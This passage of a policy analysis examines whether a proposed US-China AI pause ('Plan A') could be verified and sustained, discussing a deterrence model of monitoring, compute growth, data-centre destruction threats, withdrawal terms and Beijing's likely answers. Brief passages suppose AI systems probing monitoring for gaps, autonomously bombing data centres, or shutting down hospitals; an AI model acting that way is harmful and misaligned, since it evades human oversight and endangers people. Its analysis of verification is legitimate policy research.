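Nine months is close to the recent trend, since Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles in about that time. At the slowest growth rate Plan A expects, the pause would just about last its planned five years. At the fastest, it would fail before the end of the second year unless monitoring became cheaper. Whether the pause can hold may therefore depend on how fast compute grows.

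Even the estimate in the last row may be too optimistic. The countries in Gan's model stop when AI can automate machine learning engineering, while under Plan A they would stop when AI reaches about the level of the best human experts. In Gan's calibration, research at that higher level goes ten times as fast with the same compute, so a breakout could be much quicker.

### How far to trust the dates

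These dates are not forecasts, because the month in which an agreement fails depends on numbers that Gan had to choose. He says that no evidence guides some of the values he assigns to the outcomes, and he takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The direction of the effect seems solid, since growing compute shortens the response window in every version he tries.

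Deterrence also leaves more risk than most governments would accept. At the minimum rate of monitoring, a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of succeeding. In Gan's model, this is tolerable because a rational rival would not try. A president who would accept at most a 10% chance of a successful breakout would need a monitoring rate of 0.19 even at the start, about three and a half times the rate Gan's countries are willing to pay for.

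A country must also be willing to answer cheating, which in the model means restarting its own AI development. If racing is very dangerous, restarting may be worse than letting the cheater win. Gan tests this with a scenario in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At first the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart doesn't deter cheating, and no amount of monitoring helps. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat believable, and the agreement can be sustained from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Kokotajlo wants a deal because he fears a race, but the same fear could make a country's threat to restart less believable.

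Other assumptions may make cheating look more tempting than it is. Gan counts a country as beaten once its rival passes the frontier where both had stopped. In his simulation, a follower that cheats throughout a three-year pause overtakes the halted leader, but the leader still reaches top-expert AI first after restarting on schedule. If all that matters is who reaches that level first, the follower gains little from cheating.

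Gan accounts for the money and staff needed for monitoring but not the risk of exposing secrets. Coe and Vaynman think this risk is the main reason arms control is rare, so in a more complete model cooperation would probably end sooner or never start. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. Real inspectors might mistake a hospital's new computers for a training run, and a government that restarted development on such evidence would destroy the agreement. However, Gan also leaves out the benefits of repeatedly renewing a deal, which could give both countries more reason to comply.

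### Letting compute grow more slowly

Limiting how many chips each country may add is the obvious way to preserve the response window. In Gan's model, the window stops shrinking if research capacity stops growing. Chip factories are few and easy to spot, so inspectors could check this limit more easily than almost any other term of a strict agreement.

Forethought, a research organisation, makes this objection most forcefully. Plan A holds back new algorithms but lets the world's compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project thinks each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. On those figures, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. The two governments would also have a growing list of published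 algorithms that they had banned as too dangerous, which a cheat could use immediately.

Forethought leans towards the reverse arrangement, at least at first. Governments would ban new chip factories and data centres and let algorithms improve slowly. They could add compute later if that proved safer, but would find it very hard to demolish factories they had already built. One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion guessed that tightly restricting the supply of compute could by itself gain 15 to 30 years.

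But compute is useful for safety as well as cheating. Developers with plenty of it can make models more capable by making them larger, without giving up readable reasoning. Algorithms, unlike chips, also leak to covert projects. And a small hidden project is more dangerous when everyone else has stopped building, because the legal projects have less compute to respond with. Forethought itself isn't sure which approach is safer. A reviewer of Plan A also doubted that speed matters most, and thought a fast intelligence explosion after years of alignment research might be less dangerous than a slower one today.

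Beijing would have its own objection to freezing compute at present levels, because a freeze would preserve a large American advantage, much as a freeze on warheads would have in 2020. China would probably want a common ceiling that left it room to grow.

### Data centres where the rival can destroy them

Plan A lets compute grow and relies on each country's ability to destroy the other's compute to keep that growth safe. This is called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States might put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, close to China, while China put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular coded messages from the other country to keep running. If either country cheated, the other would stop sending the messages and bomb the cheater's data centres. The summary of Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours describes this as making progress reversible,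 because the targets would be the computers added after the deal.

It is a clever answer to the problem in Gan's model, because a country could punish a cheat without racing itself. It also shortens the response from months to hours. Forethought raises three difficulties:

1. Detection would have to be very fast. If an intelligence explosion takes a few days, inspectors who need a week are useless, and the cheat may have copied its model weights out of the building before the bombs fall.
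2. The cheat would prepare. It could secretly disable the switches in its chips and send soldiers to defend its data centres. Keeping its forces out of the host country would help.
3. The other country might not go through with it, which Forethought considers the most serious difficulty.

If the United States cheats and China responds by destroying American data centres, China can expect to lose its own in return, and with them much of its economy. To stop America from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that build them. China might even end up further behind. By Forethought's figures, America would have 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20%. But each country could keep older chips in storage, beyond the other's reach, and America would have 80% of those to China's 8%. If only the stored chips survived, China would go from having more than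 half as much compute as America to having a tenth as much.

Fear of retaliation would discourage a country from striking a rival that cheats, whereas in nuclear deterrence it stops a country from striking first. A few days' hesitation might be enough for the cheat to win. A third power makes this worse. If Europe reached the frontier and put some of its data centres near China and some near America, neither country could shut Europe down alone, and America would have to rely on China for part of its own protection.

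Forethought suggests responding to growing danger by programming reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for a human decision. This would make the threat more credible. But in Bessent's account, Trump and Xi agreed that AI should never take "major military action" on its own, so the two governments would have to abandon one of their few understandings about AI to enforce a much larger agreement.

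### Sabotage without a treaty

Some strategists think rivals would stop each other from building superintelligence even without an agreement. A government that saw its rival getting close could corrupt the training run by hacking, damage the power supply or, as a last resort, attack the data centre. Each side would know this and hold back. Such threats could also support a treaty, because a country whose rival cheated would have an option besides racing or surrendering.

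Sabotage is much less useful against a covert project than a large, known one, because a government can't sabotage a site it hasn't found. Even when it has found a site, its engineers may be unable to tell from outside whether the data centre is training a forbidden model or a permitted one, and a mistaken attack on the territory of a nuclear power could start a war. Hacking is less dangerous, but the rival may repair the damage in weeks without knowing who caused it, in which case the attack would delay the project without deterring further cheating. A country that expects sabotage also has good reason to hide its work, which makes honest inspections harder.

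### Leaving in the open

A deal can fail without either side cheating. The AI Futures Project itself estimates, according to Friedman, that a deal like Plan A would have about a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. Good terms for leaving could make such a failure less dangerous, because a government that can withdraw openly has less reason to cheat.

Finke looked at how earlier treaties end, including those on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the ozone layer. None of them set conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Their provisions on ending mostly cover a country that wants to leave early. For AI, he recommends a fixed first period in which a new organisation works out what would make it safe to raise the limits. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

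He chose four months because companies have built a frontier data centre that quickly, though even the fastest plans for the largest ones take about a year. He was concerned that an outside country might start building and that the members would need time to stay ahead of it. Between Washington and Beijing, the notice would also warn one country of the other's plans without it having to detect them. This would work only if inspectors stayed until the last day, because a country that expelled them when it gave notice would have four months to advance unseen.

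A fixed end date also has a flaw. Companies that expect the limits to lapse would spend the last year buying chips and preparing large training runs, so both countries would be ready to scale up rapidly as soon as the agreement ended. A review is safer than an expiry if the old limits stay in force until both sides agree to change them. Gan proposes that a longer agreement should either require faster detection as time passes or restart development earlier. The two governments could combine these ideas by holding a review every six months and continuing the pause only if inspectors could show that they had become faster at detecting violations since the last review.

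### Weak enforcement at the start

AI could become the best means of inspection, because it could read every log at a data centre and compare millions of shipping records. In Plan A's scenario, tools such as lie detectors and audits that protect secrets make its authors very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. The reviewer who questioned the danger of speed pointed out that these tools will be fairly weak when the deal has to begin, around 2029 or 2030, and will get much stronger later.

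This is less alarming in Gan's model than it sounds, because the response window is longest at the start. The amount of monitoring needed roughly doubles between month 0 and month 24. If AI made inspectors twice as effective for the same money over those two years, the agreement would be about as secure at the end as at the beginning. Nobody has shown that inspection tools would improve that quickly, and the same advances would also help a government that wanted to cheat. A government with millions of expert-level AI systems could use them to look for gaps in the monitoring. Forethought therefore wants AI systems everywhere to refuse that kind of work, although a government planning to cheat would surely train its own systems to comply.

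Each government will have its best opportunity to hide chips before inspectors finish counting them. In Plan A, the covert project starts with chips that its government diverts before monitoring is complete. The two governments could reduce this risk by starting to count chips and test monitors before they agree to any limits. Neither would have to slow down, and tracking chips doesn't require advanced AI. Scher and Thiergart list tracking chips, securing their supply chain and building data centres that both sides trust among the work that governments must begin early. A government that waits until a crisis to begin will have to rely on cameras, inspectors and spies.

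## How China's leadership might respond to a strict proposal

The United States and China could start counting chips without committing to anything, but an offer from an American president would force China's leaders to decide whether to accept. Under a hypothetical offer made early in 2027, both countries would observe a three-year limit on the compute used to train any one model. Auditors from each country would work in the other's frontier data centres, and companies would publish nearly all their frontier research as they did it. The United States would keep its controls on chip exports.

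Xi Jinping could accept a strict American proposal, accept it in principle but ask for concessions in return, make a counter-offer through the United Nations, agree only to the narrow parts, sign while keeping a covert project, or refuse it as an attempt to contain China. No American government has made such an offer, so predictions of his answer have to rely on how China has reacted to unofficial proposals.

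### The reactions so far

Amodei's essay on slowing down AI, published on 12 September 2026, was the closest thing to a test of how Beijing would respond. The Global Times attacked it the next day as a plan to contain China. On 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering" but also said that all parties should work together on AI, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Stan reported that the commerce ministry responded too, which suggests that Beijing saw the essay partly in terms of the chip dispute.

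In the remarks news agencies quoted, Guo neither accepted nor rejected a joint slowdown. He was answering a question about an essay that called a Chinese lead in AI a "grave danger" to the world, and few governments would have responded warmly to that. Trump rejected a slowdown the same day, so a Chinese official who welcomed the idea would have been supporting a slowdown of American AI that the American president opposed.

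Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had published his own essay on the Sunday. He accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, The Korea Times reported. He had probably written most of it before Amodei's appeared, so it may be a better guide to the security ministry's unprompted views.

Chinese officials and state newspapers seem to have said nothing publicly about Plan A, and the large Chinese AI companies have apparently taken no position on it or on Amodei's essay. Scholars have been more forthcoming. Liu Chong's proposal for a common language of AI risk, made after the September summit, included criteria for stopping training.

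| Answer | Closest evidence on the public record | Early sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptance | Scholars at a state think tank say only China and the United States can lead on AI rules | An exception for foreign auditors in China's secrecy law |
| Acceptance at a price | Repeated official complaints about chip controls | The commerce ministry takes a leading part in the talks |
| United Nations | Long-standing official support for UN rules | A Chinese draft circulates in New York before technical talks with Washington |
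| Narrow parts only | The AI dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 | Dates for joint exercises, but no working group on verification |
| Signature with a covert project | None | Late chip declarations, and leading researchers who stop publishing |
| Refusal | Attacks by state newspapers on calls to slow down | A legal warning to Chinese companies not to cooperate |

### Acceptance, and its price

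Xi would have the most reason to accept if he feared an American breakthrough, since the ceiling would bind American companies too. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A considers China's agreement plausible, partly on the grounds that Beijing shares American worries about social disruption.

A Chinese official could also recommend the offer without conceding that China was behind, by presenting China as signing as one of two responsible great powers. In a May 2026 essay, summarised by AI Safety in China, the state think tank CICIR argued that only China and the United States had the capacity, resources and convening power to lead the world towards effective AI governance. It also warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises.

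Xi would be taking a large risk by agreeing to a strict proposal. American auditors might come across military projects, and a three-year deal signed in early 2027 would pass to a new American president in January 2029. Today's leaders don't seem frightened enough to accept that risk.

If China's leaders see AI mainly as a source of growth, they would be more likely to agree in principle and send back a list of demands. They could ask Washington to drop restrictions on Chinese chips abroad, take companies off its blacklists and sell China more American chips. The first two would not require the United States to hand over any compute. Beijing has already objected to restrictions on Chinese chips abroad. *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"* (Bishop, 2025) reports that in May 2025, after Washington warned companies against using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, China's commerce ministry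 accused the United States of depriving other countries of the right to develop advanced chips and AI.

Compute parity would be a much larger concession for the United States. A ceiling on each training run makes the largest models equal, but the country with more chips can still run more experiments and serve more customers. Suppose the United States has five times as much compute as China and agrees to freeze its total for the three years of the deal. If China's compute doubled every nine months, it would catch up in about 21 months. If it doubled every 18 months, catching up would take about 42 months, and the deal would expire first. How much a promise of parity is worth would therefore depend on how many chips Chinese factories could make and how many Washington let China buy.

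Bargaining would also delay any agreement. While the two sides argued over chips, American companies would keep training larger models, and a frightened leadership would want to stop that training above all. A long list of demands would therefore suggest that Beijing was not very frightened.

### The United Nations, or the narrow parts

Beijing could look constructive by replying through the UN, without having to admit any auditors. This would please developing countries, and Washington would probably have to be the one to refuse. It would also fit Xi's statement to a Politburo study session in April 2025, in the official account that Bishop quotes, that AI can become "an international public good". But a negotiation among nearly 200 governments would restrain American companies slowly, if at all, so Chinese leaders who expected an American superintelligence within three years would be unlikely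 to choose it.

China's leaders might still want the UN involved after settling the main terms with Washington. Plan A allows for something similar. According to 80,000 Hours, its agreement would start with two countries and eventually include all those with major AI programmes or a part in the chip supply chain. If Chinese diplomats circulated a draft at the UN before any Chinese engineer had met the Americans to discuss inspections, it would probably mean Beijing was more interested in appearing to respond than in slowing AI development.

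China's current leaders would most likely agree only to the narrow parts of a strict proposal, because they have already done so once. On 26 September, less than two weeks after the attacks on Amodei's essay, China's State Council confirmed the AI dialogue and the incident channel, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Beijing could add joint exercises and exchanges on testing, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has proposed. AI Safety in China reported that before the May summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", which supports safety checks but does not require a limit on how fast AI develops.

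With this answer, China would get an explanation when an American AI agent did something unintended, and its own companies would face almost no burden. It would be a bad choice if China's leaders had misjudged the American lead, because the United States might no longer be offering a ceiling by the time they found out. The United States could propose a joint audit of one old model from each country to test whether China was willing to go further. China would have little reason to agree if it never intended to admit auditors.

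### Signing and cheating

Xi could also sign the agreement and keep a secret project as insurance against American cheating. He would be most tempted if he feared the American lead but thought AI was easy to control. The Soviet Union did something similar when it spied on the Manhattan Project during its wartime alliance with the United States.

Plan A estimates that hidden chips alone would need more than a decade to produce a superintelligence, so a secret project would gain China little while the deal lasted. If inspectors found it, American companies would be free to race again with far more compute than the project had. The project would be more useful if the deal collapsed for another reason, since its engineers would already have experience with research that everyone else had stopped.

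Some breaches would not need a decision by Xi. *Local detours on a narrow path* concludes that *A Narrow Path*, an earlier treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, has a good chance of struggling in China because it relies on unrealistic assumptions about one-party systems. For example, a provincial official who had promised growth might leave a local company's chips out of the declaration, and American inspectors who found them could easily mistake them for part of a state project.

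When researchers suddenly stop publishing, they may be doing secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Chinese engineers publish so much about AI that a similar stop would be easy to notice, especially if well-known people also left their companies. It would not prove that China was cheating, because companies also stop publishing to protect their products.

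### Refusal as containment

Refusing would keep foreign auditors out of Chinese data centres and would be easy to defend at home. It would also leave American companies free to continue, and Beijing would share the blame if one of them caused a disaster. China would be fairly likely to refuse the offer as described, because it leaves in place the chip controls that help keep China's total compute below America's. Beijing could see that as what Friedman calls "technologically enforced containment".

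The wording of the offer could matter almost as much. Xiao thinks talk of an "AI race" weakens the incentive to be safe and makes each side trust the other less. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the AI researcher Richard Ngo had criticised Plan A for reinforcing the idea of a race, and that Ngo might be right. But Plan A also relies on the race as China's main reason to sign. An American president might do best to talk publicly about a danger to both countries and let Chinese leaders consider for themselves what a slowdown would do for their position.

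A legal warning would be more serious than a hostile editorial. Events in September showed that such an editorial does not mean Beijing has made up its mind. In its May 2025 statement, quoted by Bishop, the commerce ministry said that anyone who helped carry out the American measures on Ascend chips could be violating China's law against foreign sanctions. If the ministry gave Chinese AI companies a similar warning about American auditors, Beijing would find it awkward to change course later.

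Xi could give more than one answer. In the same week, Chinese officials could denounce the offer in a newspaper, praise the UN in New York and ask for chips in a private meeting. Washington should give the private request the most weight.

### If the terms or circumstances changed

Filtered transparency, in which the public sees only redacted reports, would probably make Beijing less likely to refuse outright, because less of the political tuning of Chinese models would become public. But Beijing would also get less in return for admitting the same auditors, so it might ask for more chips.

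The filter would make some kinds of cheating harder and others easier. It would leave a covert project with less to copy, which matters more if the project depends on outside research. But *AI 2040 transparency plan* warns that a company or country could outwit a few overstretched government auditors much more easily than it could predict what the whole public might find in its logs. That risk matters more for a forbidden training run inside a declared data centre. If Planned Obsolescence is right that limited audits are more likely than full openness, Beijing may never receive the more open offer.

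If Washington restrained its own companies first, as Kokotajlo now recommends, a deal might become more likely, but Xi might also be tempted to wait. If the American lead is six months, and American companies halve their pace while Chinese companies keep theirs, China catches up in a year without signing anything. Xi would gain less by waiting if having less to copy slowed Chinese companies too. Washington could discourage waiting by announcing that its limits would lapse on a fixed date unless China matched them.

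Beijing might adopt the proposal's terms in its own law without signing a treaty. That would suit scholars such as Cai Cuihong, who reject rules written by Americans alone. It could also be a step towards Plan A, under which each country regulates its own companies and other countries verify the results. But without foreign auditors, Washington would have to rely on Chinese regulators. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, by a Plan A author, notes that Washington would also want a full agreement more as its lead shrank.

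A grave AI accident would do the most to make China's leaders more willing to accept a strict proposal, but its effect would depend on whose AI caused it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that deadly mistakes with military AI would recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". If a Chinese model shut down hospitals in a Chinese city, the leaders would have a reason of their own to want a ceiling. If an American model did it, they would first have to decide whether it was an attack. They might then demand limits on American companies alone, which Washington would almost certainly refuse.

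A Taiwan crisis would have the opposite effect. If it began before Xi had answered, he would probably set the offer aside, since Beijing broke off security talks over Taiwan in 2022 and 2024. A crisis after the deal had begun would be more dangerous. In the example Kokotajlo gave Lawfare, a conflict over Taiwan ends the openness, and each side assumes the other is racing. By then the world has perhaps 100 times as much compute as when the deal started, which he estimates would make AI research about ten times faster.

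Taiwan would complicate the offer even in calm times, because its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Inspectors would need to track those chips from the production line, and Beijing would reject any text that treated Taiwan as a state. Nuclear inspections face the same problem. Taiwan is not a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the agency still checks its nuclear material under a 1971 arrangement with Taiwan and the United States. Negotiators could probably agree on a similar arrangement for chip factories, but an official who wanted to delay the deal could argue about it for months.

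### Published odds

Most of the published odds come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A. Its announcement of 9 July 2026 called the plan "what we think should happen, not what will happen", though "plausible enough to aim for". The project gave a number in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded on 27 and 28 July. The summary published with the interview put "the probability of Plan A (or something like it) actually happening at 5–20%".

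In a Lawfare interview with Kokotajlo on 3 August, Kevin Frazier said Kokotajlo now thought that "Plan A may be 18% likely, an improvement on 15% likely", and attributed the change to the break-in at Hugging Face. Frazier also said the chance that Washington would simply keep racing had fallen from 30% to 20% over the same period. Kokotajlo did not dispute these figures.

If the figures are right, the break-in made racing ten percentage points less likely but Plan A only three points more likely. Most of those ten points must have gone to other courses, such as slowing down without China, shutting AI development down, or slowing China by force or tighter export controls. An accident can therefore turn Washington against racing without leading it to make an offer that Beijing would like.

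None of these forecasts separately estimates whether Beijing would accept, because an American president would also have to propose the deal. Plan A's 18% forecast would imply about a 60% chance that Beijing accepts an offer if it assumed a 30% chance of one being made, or about a 30% chance if it assumed a 60% chance. Plan A also gives a deal like this about a 48% chance of collapsing or suffering serious damage within ten years. Combined with the 18%, that implies about a 9% chance that a deal is reached and lasts ten years without serious damage.

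A 2023 post on an online forum estimated the prospects for a treaty to regulate training runs. It assumed that the public and policymakers in both countries had become highly alarmed about extreme risks from AI, and that advocates were pushing hard for a treaty. Even then, it gave only about a 40% chance that the two governments would negotiate seriously. It estimated that a signed agreement would come about four years after the alarm, with a likely range of two to eight. American agreements with Moscow on long-range nuclear weapons had taken 3.4 years on average to negotiate.

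At that speed, an alarm in early 2027 would lead to a signed agreement in early 2031. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will take over all AI research by the end of 2028. If he is right, a president who waited for an accident before drafting the offer would probably be too late, even if Xi were ready to accept it.
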